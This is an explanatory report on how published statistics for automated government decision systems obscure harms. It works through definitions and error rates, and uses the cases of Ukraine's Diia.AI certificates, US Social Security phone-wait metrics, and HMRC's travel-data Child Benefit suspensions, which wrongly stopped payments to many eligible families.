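# What official deployment statistics reveal and conceal about harms from automated decisions

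## What deployment statistics count and what counts as harm

Deployment statistics are the figures a public agency publishes about an automated decision system in use, not results from tests before launch. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person, such as whether they get a benefit, keep it, or owe money back. The term also covers software that only selects people for human review. Agencies mostly publish how many cases a system handles and how fast (its throughput), what share it completes without staff (its automation rate), how much money it saves, how satisfied its users are, and how many of them complain. Most of these figures don't count the people an agency wrongly turned away or accused, but an outsider who wants that number has to start from them.

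Software need not be advanced to cause harm. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) place "hand-coded" systems, in which people write the rules and the software learns nothing from data, in a separate class. Their standard example is the administration of benefits. Such rules can be easy to understand and still go wrong when applied to real records. They point out that a rule that refuses anyone out of work for more than six months looks neutral but may discriminate against women on maternity leave.

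Official definitions are often narrower than the one above, and they differ from each other. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that assists or replaces human judgment, including one that only gives an officer a score to see before deciding. It leaves out plain calculations and clear-cut legal rules such as a minimum age, although an agency that coded the age rule wrongly could still refuse eligible people. Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), limits the term to significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement. In the US, the safeguards in the White House budget office's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025) apply to AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision,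 and its definition of AI excludes hand-coded software that runs only on rules written by people.

These differences matter in practice because a system that falls outside a definition is not covered by any reporting duty that depends on it. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) recounts how a New York City task force on automated decision systems spent its first months failing to agree on what it was studying, including whether an Excel spreadsheet counted.

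### Three kinds of system

Some systems respond to a person's request for a document by assembling it from records the state already holds, as Ukraine now does with income certificates. This requires little judgment, and a completed request is usually a good outcome for the person who made it. The main danger is a wrong entry that another office later relies on.

Other systems decide entitlement by applying legal conditions to someone's circumstances, then granting, refusing, adjusting or ending a payment. Completion is a much less informative measure for these systems, because a refusal issued in two minutes is as complete as a grant issued just as quickly, and both raise throughput and the automation rate by the same amount.

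A third group of systems selects people for investigation. The software flags a case as suspicious or in need of checking, and an official is supposed to decide what happens next. Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot worked this way, as does the UK model that screens requests for Universal Credit advances. The flag is not formally a decision, but an agency may stop payment while it checks, which leaves the person without the money just as a refusal would.

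One agency can run all of these, and a single product can combine them. OMB's list of high-impact uses puts the adjudication of benefit requests, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties in one item. Keeping them separate is safer when reading statistics, because a high completion rate is a good sign for issuing certificates but little evidence about how well a system decides entitlement.

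### One case from application to correction

Each published figure comes from a particular stage of a case. The table shows every stage a benefit claim can go through, though most claims stop at the notice.

| Stage | What happens | Figure an agency can take there |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A person submits a claim | Claims received |
| Score or rule | Software applies conditions or assigns a risk score | Automation rate; number of flags |
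| Decision | The agency grants, refuses, suspends or demands repayment | Cases completed; time to decision; share granted; savings |
| Notice | The person learns the outcome and the reasons | Satisfaction, if the agency surveys people |
| Objection | The person complains or asks for another look | Complaints; requests for review |
| Review | An official or a tribunal re-examines the decision | Reversal rate |
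| Correction | The agency restores payment or cancels a debt | Arrears paid; time from error to repair |

*Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a quarterly bulletin from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, has figures for several of these stages. The benefit helps with the extra costs of disability, and officials rather than software make the decisions, so the bulletin is useful here only as an example of how to count. In the quarter ending April 2026, the department registered 250,000 new claims and cleared 240,000, a count that includes awards, refusals and withdrawals. The median new claim under the normal rules took 18 weeks from registration to decision.

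The reversal rate, meaning the share of decisions overturned, depends heavily on the denominator. Between January 2021 and December 2025 the department made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment. Claimants asked for a reconsideration of 20% of them and appealed against 7%. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard, which was 3% of all the initial decisions. Both rates are correct, but the first makes the department look much less reliable. Neither is an error rate, because nobody re-examined the decisions that claimants did not challenge. Many of those claimants had an award and were content with it, but others may have had a good case and not pursued it.

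Agencies that review decisions without waiting for objections can find errors that nobody complained about. In US unemployment insurance, for example, the Department of Labor assesses the accuracy of denied as well as paid claims, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the workers' rights group NELP.

### The harms at issue

A wrongful refusal occurs when an agency turns down someone who meets the legal conditions. Gules-Guctas, in *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, examined 71 US court dockets over disability, unemployment and food benefits, and traced the software's departures from the law to flawed data, bad design choices and the limits of the systems themselves. Dockets are good evidence of how such errors arise but not of how common they are, since only people who sued appear in them.

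Wrongful suspension, as in the UK child benefit cases, cuts off money that someone is already receiving and has probably committed to rent or food. If the agency later restores every payment, a year-end table of benefits paid would show nothing unusual.

A false accusation adds an allegation of dishonesty, often with a penalty or a debt. The damage can continue after the error is corrected. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes bankruptcies, lost jobs and ruined credit among people whom Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused of fraud.

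Delay harms people even when the eventual decision is right, and an average doesn't show how long the longest waits were. DWP's *The journey time distributions of Personal Independence Payment (PIP) new claims* covers about 767,000 new claims cleared in the year to March 2025. The department cleared 50.9% of them within 75 working days, but 84,300 took between six months and a year, and another 4,600 took more than a year. The median would be the same no matter how far past a year those 4,600 claims ran.

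The burden of proving eligibility is harder to count. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide it into learning costs (finding out what exists and what it requires), compliance costs (the time and paperwork) and psychological costs. Automated matching can add to all three, because a wrongly matched claimant has to disprove a record that someone else created. Gilman cites a government audit of property searches on US benefit claimants, in which 7% of the search results produced a false match and only 4.6% produced an accurate match that affected eligibility. A falsely matched claimant who shows that the house belongs to someone with the same name keeps the benefit, and the agency's outcome figures record no error.

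Finally, some eligible people never apply. They may not know about the benefit, or may expect not to get through the process. No agency has a file on them, so they are missing from every figure in the table of stages. Researchers estimate their number from household surveys, but the National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) cautions that these estimates contain some error.

All six are things that happened or failed to happen, so someone could in principle count them. Their consequences vary much more. *Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists ruined credit, lost independence, worsened health and preventable death among the results of faulty benefit algorithms. A count of wrong decisions doesn't measure how severe these results are, so even a perfect count would be less informative than a measure of suffering, though it would still be far more than most agencies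 publish.

### Right and wrong flags

For systems that select or refuse people, four outcomes are possible. Take a fraud screen:

| | Fraud present | No fraud |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the case** | Right flag (a) | Wrong flag (b) |
| **System does not flag the case** | Missed case (c) | Rightly left alone (d) |

Four rates come out of this table, and official documents and press reports often confuse them.

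- The base rate is the share of all cases in which fraud is really present: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).
- The hit rate is the share of flagged cases that later prove to be correct flags: a / (a + b). Statisticians call it precision.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that were wrong flags: b / (a + b), or one minus the hit rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing wrong in their case whom the system flags all the same: b / (b + d).

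The false discovery rate and the false positive rate have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged, but different denominators. A claimant who has just received a letter wants to know the false discovery rate, which is the share of people flagged who did nothing wrong. An honest person who is thinking of applying has more use for the false positive rate, which is the share of honest people who are flagged. "Accuracy", in its usual statistical sense, is (a + d) divided by all cases. Gilman reports that California cleared more than 600,000 of the 1.1 million unemployment claims that a commercial fraud screen had flagged, "for a mere forty-six percent accuracy rate", but that 46% is a hit rate, because it is a share of the flagged claims rather than of all claims.

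The hit rate depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a screen catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1,000 claims in 10,000 are fraudulent, it flags 900 of those and 450 of the 9,000 honest claims, for a hit rate of 67%. If only 100 in 10,000 are fraudulent, it flags 90 of them and 495 honest claims, and the hit rate falls to 15%, even though the software and its false positive rate are the same. With base rate *p*, detection share *s* and false positive rate *f*, the hit rate is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). So a screen that worked well on a high-risk group can perform badly on claimants in general.

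An agency that properly investigates every flagged case can fill in the top row of the table. The bottom row stays blank until somebody also checks a sample of the cases the system did not flag, and without that row nobody can state the base rate or the exact false positive rate.

### Two invented agencies

The same table works for refusals if "ineligible" replaces "fraud present" and "refused" replaces "flagged". In an invented example, two agencies, A and B, each decide 100,000 claims a year and refuse 10,000. All their grants are correct.

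| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| *Published* | | |
| Claims decided | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Claims refused | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Median time to decision | 2 days | 2 days |
| Satisfied applicants | 88% | 88% |
| Complaints | 150 | 150 |
| *Not published* | | |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 6,000 |
| Wrong refusals as a share of all refusals | 2% | 60% |
| Share of eligible applicants refused | 0.2% | 6.25% |
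| Share of all decisions correct | 99.8% | 94% |

The two agencies could plausibly have the same figures in the upper half of the table. Speed does not depend on whether a refusal is right. Satisfaction can easily match because 90,000 people at each agency got what they asked for, and they make up most of any survey of applicants. Both agencies could also receive 150 complaints. Agency A's might come largely from people who were correctly refused but disagree. Agency B's might all come from people who were wrongly refused, even if only one in forty of them wrote in.

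Suppose B publishes an accuracy figure. It made 90,000 correct grants and 4,000 correct refusals, so it can truthfully report that 94% of its decisions are correct, although most of its refusals are wrong. Grants outnumber refusals nine to one, so when all the grants are right, accuracy cannot fall below 90%, even if every refusal is wrong.

The 94% is also less informative to someone who does not know that the grants are sound. The 6,000 wrong decisions it implies could all be refusals of eligible people, or they could all be payments to ineligible people, in which case no eligible applicant lost anything. Without the accuracy figure, an outsider knows even less, because the volume, speed, satisfaction and complaint figures that the two agencies publish are consistent with any number of wrong refusals from zero to 10,000.

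Many levels of harm fit the same published figures. This does not make B's figures dishonest, and it gives no reason to suspect that a real agency with similar figures resembles B rather than A. But telling those levels apart takes a different kind of count, such as a random audit, which fully re-examines decisions drawn at random whether or not anyone complained. A small audit would be enough here, because an auditor who checked 100 refusals from each agency should expect to find about 2 wrong ones at A and about 60 at B.

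## Figures for volume, speed and automation

Case counts, response times and automation rates are the easiest figures for an agency to publish, because the software logs them as it runs and nobody has to open a file to check whether the outcome was right. These figures can also differ enormously for the same work, depending on what the agency counts.

In September 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Diia.AI, a chat agent on Diia, the state's online portal for public services. According to the minister's figures, reported in dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state*, 4,364 people used it on the first day. They opened 6,366 dialogues and sent 19,344 messages, and the agent issued 425 income certificates. The largest of these first-day counts is about 45 times the smallest.

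A "user" may be someone who opened the chat out of curiosity. The number of messages goes up when an assistant works badly, because people it misunderstands have to ask again. The number of completed services comes closest to measuring outcomes, but it leaves out everyone who asked for a service and didn't get it. The ministry gave the number of people who got a certificate but not the number who asked for one, so an outsider can't work out a completion rate.

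Reported speed depends on when the measurement starts and stops. The UK's median time for new disability benefit claims, for instance, excludes time before registration and any challenge after the decision. A chatbot's response time may be measured only to the first reply, even if that reply doesn't help. Averages also tend to cover only finished cases, leaving out people who gave up or were still waiting when the agency compiled the figure. A service can therefore look faster because it drove away the people who would have waited longest.

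An automation rate needs a denominator, which can be every request or only the kinds of request the software is allowed to take. It also needs a rule for what counts as completing a request. Agencies often publish the rate without stating either the denominator or the rule.

### Diia.AI's income certificates

OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) describes the agent's first service, which issues income certificates. A person types "I need an income certificate", and the document arrives in their portal account, with an email notification. The certificate lists the income paid to that person and the tax withheld, using data from a state register, and carries the tax service's electronic seal.

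Officials released the usage figures piecemeal. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister at the time, gave the 2025 figures, which the technology site dev.ua published in *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"* and *1.2 million daily users and over 160 digital services* (2025). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reports the March 2026 figures. In May the ministry added a version of the agent to the Diia mobile app. A deputy minister gave user numbers for both versions in an interview, RBC-Ukraine's *Міф про вибори в "Дії" та нові сервіси на літо* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) gives the app version's first-month total.

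| Date | Users, portal | Income certificates, portal | Users, mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day, September 2025 | 4,364 | 425 | not yet launched |
| End of September 2025 | over 35,000 | over 1,000 | not yet launched |
| End of 2025 | not given | over 5,000 | not yet launched |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | over 6,000 | not yet launched |
| Mid-May 2026, first 24 hours of the app version | not given | not given | 100,000 |
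| Early June 2026 | over 350,000 | not given | almost 2 million |
| Mid-June 2026 | not given | not given | 3 million |

By March there was roughly one certificate for every 33 users, so the user count is a poor guide to how many people got a document from the agent. The ratio is not a failure rate, because the agent also gives advice on more than 150 services and most users may never have wanted a certificate.

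The first day was also unusually busy, accounting for up to two-fifths of the first month's certificates. The agent issued 23% of all income certificates ordered that day. Six months later, the ministry was still quoting that share, rounded up to a quarter, in *A global case study from Google* (2026).

State Tax Service of Ukraine's *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (2025) reports that 381,500 people applied for income certificates through the ordinary portal between the start of 2025 and 17 April, or about 3,600 a day. The agent issued 6,000 or so certificates in half a year, about 30 a day. The ordinary portal would have handled that many in under two days. The comparison is rough, since one source counts people and the other certificates, and demand may be higher early in the year. The launch-day figures imply a lower total of about 1,850 certificates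 a day across both routes, but the agent's 30 a day is still under 2% of that, far below a quarter.

The jump to 3 million users in the app came mostly from making the agent available to more people. Officials told a parliamentary hearing in August 2026 that Diia has 24 million users (Verkhovna Rada Committee on Digital Transformation, *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової трансформації*, 2026). The app version also handles different tasks from the portal version. At launch, it issued residence certificates for adults and children and took payment of traffic fines (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). The portal and app totals therefore can't be read as one series, and adding them could count many people twice.

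EconoTimes wrote that the 3 million had used the agent "to generate records and pay fines". The user counts don't establish that, because the deputy minister had encouraged people to test the agent and simply chat with it, and anyone who did so presumably became a user. The published totals don't include the number of residence certificates issued or fines paid through the chat, which would show how many people got a service.

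### The support assistant is a different product

Diia's customer support service also has an AI assistant, which answers questions but doesn't issue certificates. The ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) distinguishes this assistant from the system that does issue them, but news reports don't always do so. At the end of 2025, dev.ua reported that "the AI assistant" had processed over a million requests and generated over 5,000 certificates, which reads as if one system had done both.

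The support assistant has the more impressive automation rate. It started in June 2025, and the minister soon reported that it closed more than half of user requests. At the time, it advised on about 45 services, which accounted for some 65% of support requests, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed*. If "more than half" referred only to those services, the assistant was closing about a third of all support requests. dev.ua's *AI consultant "Diia" independently conducted over 500,000 dialogues with citizens* put the rate at 85% after half a million dialogues. razomua.media's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests* put it at about 90% after a million inquiries, when the assistant covered more than 165 services. In August 2026, the ministry reported in *One correct prompt instead of hours of routine work* (2026) that "Diia's AI assistant"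 resolves over 95% of requests.

Some of that rise is probably real improvement, since the assistant expanded from 45 services to 165. How much is hard to judge, because neither the February nor the August update defines a resolved request. Someone who reads an unhelpful answer and closes the chat needs no operator, so they could easily be counted as a success. The response time of about five seconds also leaves out part of the wait for people with difficult cases, whom the assistant sends to a form or a human operator.

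The ministry also seems to have mixed up its units. In February 2026 it wrote that the assistant had helped more than a million Ukrainians. Three months later, razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) put the total at over a million requests from almost 900,000 unique users. A cumulative count of people can't fall, so the earlier figure was probably a count of requests.

### What the certificate count is worth

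There appears to be no public figure for Diia.AI certificates that were wrong, failed to arrive or led to a dispute. In May 2026, razomua.media noted that the ministry publishes figures for coverage and speed, but neither an error percentage nor a way to appeal against what the agent does. The ministry's July update, *Just say your request* (2026), doesn't count these failures either. It does invite users to like or dislike each reply, so the ministry has at least some feedback to work from. But a dislike rates the conversation, and a user can be happy with a chat that delivered a wrong document.

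The gap matters less for this service than elsewhere. People know roughly what they earned, so they can notice if a year's salary is missing from the certificate and have good reason to complain before a bank or benefits office sees it. The language model is also unlikely to cause wrong amounts, because the ministry says it works behind a gateway without access to raw personal data. The 6,000 certificates delivered are therefore fair evidence that most recipients got something they could use, and the number of wrong certificates cannot exceed the number issued.

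Harm from a hidden risk score is much harder to detect. Suppose an agency announces that its software has scored 6,000 benefit claims for fraud. The claimants don't see their scores, and even if they did, they couldn't check them against anything they know. A claimant whose payment stops may never learn that a score was the reason. An outsider can infer from the 6,000 figure only how many people the software could have affected.

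A certificate that copies a wrong register entry still counts as a completed service, so a count of certificates doesn't reveal such errors. At the August hearing, a ministry official described people receiving tax bills for property they had sold long ago, and called such entries "dirty data". The official also described owners of war-damaged homes who discover, when they apply for compensation, that the register lacks the information they need. These examples concern property records, so they don't show how often income records are wrong, but they do show that Ukrainian registers contain errors with real consequences.

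The holder's own check also has limits. It works best for missing income, but the holder may not notice an entry that slightly overstates their income or belongs to someone else, and has no reason to report an error in their favour.

The published counts of users and messages also include people who asked the agent for a certificate and didn't get one. The OECD notes that the agent's answers can vary with the wording of a request, so someone may ask for the document, get general advice instead, and leave. The counts are the same whether that person then orders the certificate through the ordinary menu, losing a few minutes, or gives up and goes without a certificate they needed that day.

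### An average wait at US Social Security

The Ukrainian figures have had no public audit, but an auditor in the US has examined a comparable set in detail. The US figures cover the national telephone line of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits. They measure how easily people can reach the agency, not who is entitled to benefits, though a long wait can still harm someone whose payment has stopped.

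The SSA Office of the Inspector General produced *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) after Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the audit in July 2025. The auditors recalculated the agency's monthly figures from the telephone system's data for the year to September 2025, concluded that the published figures were accurate, and found that service had improved.

The main published figure was the "average speed of answer", which the agency had set a goal of reducing in its strategic plan. It was 15.9 minutes for the year, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. That figure is unlikely to match the experience of most callers who wanted to speak to a person. When the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call people back, and anyone who accepts the first offer is counted in the average as having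 waited zero minutes.

Most people took a callback. Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had stayed on the line, for an average of about 59 minutes. Another 23.8 million callers got a callback, after an average of about 111 minutes. Counting both waits in full gives

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) / 33.1 ≈ 96 minutes,

about six times the published figure. With zero in place of the 111, the same sum comes to about 17 minutes, close to what the agency reported. The small difference that remains is unsurprising, since the inputs are rounded and some callers hold for a while before accepting a later offer, in which case their time on hold does count. The auditors' own text has a slightly shorter average callback wait, 108.6 minutes, which would bring the mean to about 95.

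The agency responds that people who accept a callback are "not actively waiting on hold". This is a reasonable point. Waiting two hours for a callback is much better than spending two hours on hold, and a single average of 96 minutes treats them as equal. That supports publishing a separate figure for each kind of wait, but it doesn't justify counting a two-hour delay as zero, especially in a number that the public will take for the wait. The agency encouraged that reading in its press release on the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), where it wrote that it had cut "the average wait time" from 30 minutes in January to 7 minutes in September.

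The published figure was more reliable for the trend than for the level. Between those two months, the average time on hold fell from 100 minutes to 19, and the average wait for a callback fell from 2 hours 32 minutes to 1 hour 2 minutes, so the figure correctly showed an improvement. That was partly luck, because the figure can also fall when nothing improves. About 28% of the people who reached an employee had stayed on hold. If that share dropped to 20% while hold times stayed at 59 minutes, the average speed of answer would fall from about 17 minutes to 12, even though nobody got through any sooner.

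The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, partly because the agency also began assigning about 1,000 field office staff a day to the national line in July. Those employees don't do their field office work on the days they answer calls. Managers told the auditors that they had seen no major problems at the offices so far, but the audit did not test this. If visitors to the offices waited longer as a result, the telephone figures would not show it.

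### Calls that ended without service

All these averages leave out callers who never got through. About 25 million of the year's 94 million calls ended without service. Some callers hung up while on hold, and others got a message that all lines were full and they should try later. In March 2025, 29.4% of calls got that message, by the auditors' measure of busy lines.

Callbacks can also fail. The system tries three times and then records the call as abandoned. The agency also cancels any callback it hasn't made by the end of the day. People whose callbacks are cancelled this way accepted the agency's offer and waited for a call that never came, but neither the average speed of answer nor the average callback wait includes them. The agency kept no record of the waiting times it had quoted to people who accepted callbacks, so nobody can check how often it met them.

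The 25 million figure counts calls, and the number of callers must be smaller. Someone who hangs up twice and gets through on the third attempt adds two calls to the unserved total and one to the served total. Call volume is also an ambiguous sign of performance, because failed calls lead to more calls. The audit does not report the number of individual callers, so it doesn't show how many never reached anyone.

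### Calls handled by automation

The agency also highlighted that it had served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. Automation handled 35 million of the calls, or 37% of all calls received, and employees handled 33 million. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the previous year. The new telephone system includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions.

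These figures imply that fewer callers spoke to a person in 2025 than the year before, which the agency didn't advertise. If 68 million is a 65% increase, the previous year's total was about 41 million. Automation handled roughly 3.6 million of those calls, leaving about 37 or 38 million for employees, compared with 33 million in 2025. On this arithmetic, the whole increase came from automation. The size of the drop in calls handled by employees is uncertain because the earlier year's figures come from a different telephone system and the auditors did not check them.

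Whether the change was good for callers depends on what "handled" means. Someone who wanted the address of the nearest office is better off getting it from a machine at once than waiting an hour for a person, but a caller with a stopped payment may choose a menu option, hear a general answer and hang up. The agency counts callers as having abandoned the automated service if they leave before giving a response or completing a task, and 3.8 million did so between May and September 2025. Among callers who stayed longer, the figures can't separate those who got help from those who didn't, and the agency's post-call survey excludes people who dealt only with the machine.

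Until April 2025, the agency mistakenly counted responses in the automated menu instead of calls, so it counted a caller twice if they asked about replacing a card and then about an office location. The agency found and corrected the error itself, and the auditors accepted the figures from May onwards.

### Measures the agency took down

In the spring of 2025, an outsider could have found the callback problem without an auditor's help, because for a few months the agency published most of the data needed. In March it added 13 year-to-date measures to its website, including the average time on hold and the average wait for a callback. In April it removed ten of them but added a chart of the callback trend and live figures for both waits, updated every two minutes.

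In July the agency removed nearly all of these figures from its site. It kept the average speed of answer, the number and share of calls handled through automation, the total number of customers served, and the percentage of calls answered within various lengths of time. It stopped publishing hold and callback waits but went on recording both. In August it added the number of calls handled by employees and some comparisons with earlier years.

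Nextgov reports that Frank Bisignano, the commissioner, told lawmakers the agency had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. He may have a point, since a person who sees a two-hour wait might put off a call they need to make. But live waiting times also help people choose a quieter time to call, and a monthly average is unlikely to discourage callers because few of them will look it up. Agency staff gave the auditors a less specific explanation, that the website reflected what a changing leadership thought mattered most to the public. The agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year.

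Without the callback wait figure, people outside the agency had to measure waits in other ways. Warren's staff called the line themselves and waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes to reach someone without a callback. The auditors later put the average for callers who held in June at 64.5 minutes, so the staff's estimate was much too high, but it was still closer than the 13.3 minutes the agency reported for that month. The full-year figures came out on 22 December, five months after the senator asked for them. They didn't include a median because the agency had no data on one.

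## Hit rates and savings in fraud detection

Fraud detection figures come closer to measuring harm than call volumes do, because an agency can't calculate a hit rate without recording how flagged cases turned out. But the agency chooses whether to divide by every flag or only by the cases it opened, and whether to include unfinished cases. It also decides what confirms a flag, which might be a document, an admission or simply the claimant's failure to reply.

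A savings figure usually starts from the confirmed cases:

savings = claims stopped × average weekly payment × weeks the payments would otherwise have continued.

The agency has records for the first two terms, but nobody can observe the third, which is how long a payment would have run if the agency had left it alone. UK Child Benefit averages about £37 a week per family. Stopping the claim of a parent who has moved abroad saves about £480 if the parent would have reported the move three months later, and about £5,800 if the payments would have run for another three years.

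The formula has no term for eligible people, so the savings don't fall when the agency reverses a suspension or when a family spends time proving its case. Both figures can therefore be correct even when most of the people flagged were entitled to their money. This happened when the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), matched Child Benefit claims to travel records.

### The 2024 pilot

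HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose it, but some don't tell HMRC they have moved. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of HMRC's attempt to find them.

For the pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office returned those whom airline records showed as absent for 12 weeks or more. Airlines submit most of this data before departure, so it includes people who never boarded. The pilot used no ferry or rail data. The Home Office told HMRC that the records could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

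HMRC received 4,262 matches. It removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then searched Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for signs of continuing UK employment and removed another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, stopping payment at once and asking for evidence of residence. According to HMRC, staff decided to suspend the payments, so the matching only selected people for investigation.

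HMRC found 2,245 of these claimants (61%) ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It took the high rate as support for suspending payments immediately, but the pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. The National Audit Office's list of performance measures for the pilot includes suspected fraud, confirmed fraud and losses prevented, but no count of those families.

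The false discovery rate among people under enquiry was 39%, but the false positive rate was around 0.7%, because about 198,000 people in the sample were presumably eligible and few of them were flagged. Before the rollout, HMRC reasonably estimated that the exercise would draw in less than 1% of eligible recipients, and expected a "small additional administrational burden" for them.

### The rollout and the problems of October 2025

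HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end before beginning the wider rollout in August 2025. John-Paul Marks, its chief executive, told MPs that this was to streamline the process, according to the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). HMRC told the National Audit Office that the main reason was staffing. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time, and the check needed too much judgement for the temporary staff who replaced them. Officials agreed the change at a workshop in May, without a formal risk assessment.

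People who had travelled to the European Economic Area now got a 14-page form with 73 questions. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer search can pick up more people who went away and came back, and this one also picked up some families whose child was born after the supposed absence.

HMRC still stopped payments before asking families anything. In an internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC said it did this to protect public funds and because suspension had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility".

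New enquiries rose from a few hundred a week in August to 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October, when HMRC also handled 2,798 calls about them. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes some of the people affected. HMRC told one father it had no record of his return from a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, although he had flown out of and back into Heathrow. Another family had flown out of London and come home by ferry. HMRC told a third parent that reinstatement could take up to ten weeks after it received his documents.

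At the end of October HMRC stopped opening enquiries and ran a simplified payroll check on those already open. By mid-November it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments. It let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone and gave people another four weeks to respond. The pause also kept HMRC from suspending about 14,700 more matched claims under the same process.

### What happened to the 23,794 claims

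The National Audit Office compiled the outcomes as they stood in April 2026, from HMRC data that it had not audited.

| Outcome | Pilot | Share of pilot matches | Rollout | Share of rollout suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 54% | 9,010 | 38% |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 34% | 8,829 | 37% |
| Removed or reinstated after a payroll check | 527 | 13% | 5,327 | 22% |
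| Unresolved | 0 | 0% | 628 | 3% |
| Total | 4,183 | 100% | 23,794 | 100% |

The pilot's hit rate was 54% of the matches in this table, or 61% of the enquiries HMRC opened. The rollout's was 38% of all suspensions, or 49% excluding payroll cases. Comparing the pilot's 61% with the rollout's 38% exaggerates the decline, because only the 38% includes payroll cases. When payroll cases are treated the same way in both figures, the hit rate fell by 13 to 16 percentage points.

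A measure of harm has to treat the payroll cases differently in the two stages. HMRC removed them before suspending anyone in the pilot, so those families lost nothing, but in the rollout it had already stopped their payments. Among people whose payments HMRC suspended, the eligible share rose from 39% in the pilot to 59% in the rollout.

The National Audit Office said in its press release that "over 8000 genuine, eligible claimants" had lost payments without warning. That matches the 8,829 in the table and leaves out the 5,327 reinstated after a payroll check, although a footnote gives the 59%. The two groups total 14,156, and HMRC now counts people in both as confirmed eligible. There is still a case for the narrower count, because HMRC says the simplified check was less robust than the pilot's and worked in the claimant's favour, so a few of the 5,327 may not have been eligible.

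### How the date of counting changed the result

In September 2026, Marks (2026) sent the Treasury Committee a month-by-month history of the rollout. The table shows it alongside the numbers of eligible claimants that HMRC had reported earlier. The October to December figures are from the committee's January hearing, and the February figure is from a March letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

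| Month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, in the September history | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

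The hit rate among closed cases rose from 8% to 41% in two months, mainly because eligible cases closed sooner. HMRC could clear many of them with payroll records or a phone call, and families who needed the money had good reason to get in touch. A claimant living abroad had little reason to reply, and HMRC had to wait for the extended deadline before closing the case.

To calculate the size of the distortion, let *H* be the final hit rate, *u* the share of ineligible cases closed so far and *v* the share of eligible cases closed so far. The hit rate among closed cases is *uH* / (*uH* + *v*(1 − *H*)). By the end of December HMRC had closed about 11% of the cases it eventually found ineligible and 89% of those it found eligible. With a final hit rate of 39%, the formula gives about 7%, close to the 8% in HMRC's history.

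An interim count is safer to read as a range. In December, 1,000 of the 23,800 claims were known to be ineligible and 10,000 were still open, so the final ineligible share could be anything from 4% to 46%, a range that the 8% figure alone did not show.

Unresolved cases are only part of the explanation, however. At the January hearing Marks gave figures of 17,048 eligible, 1,109 non-compliant and about 5,600 open, and predicted that the ineligible share would settle between 30% and 50%. On those figures, the share would have reached only 28% even if every open case had turned out ineligible. The prediction still proved right because the January figures contained an error. HMRC told the committee in March that it had mistakenly included cases it had assessed but never opened, and its count of eligible claimants fell by more than 3,300.

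HMRC's earlier statements about the hit rate were too optimistic. In November 2025 it told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had found non-compliance in nearly three-quarters of enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). In an internal report that month, about 64% of cases were still expected to be ineligible, although HMRC had already begun reinstating thousands of payments.

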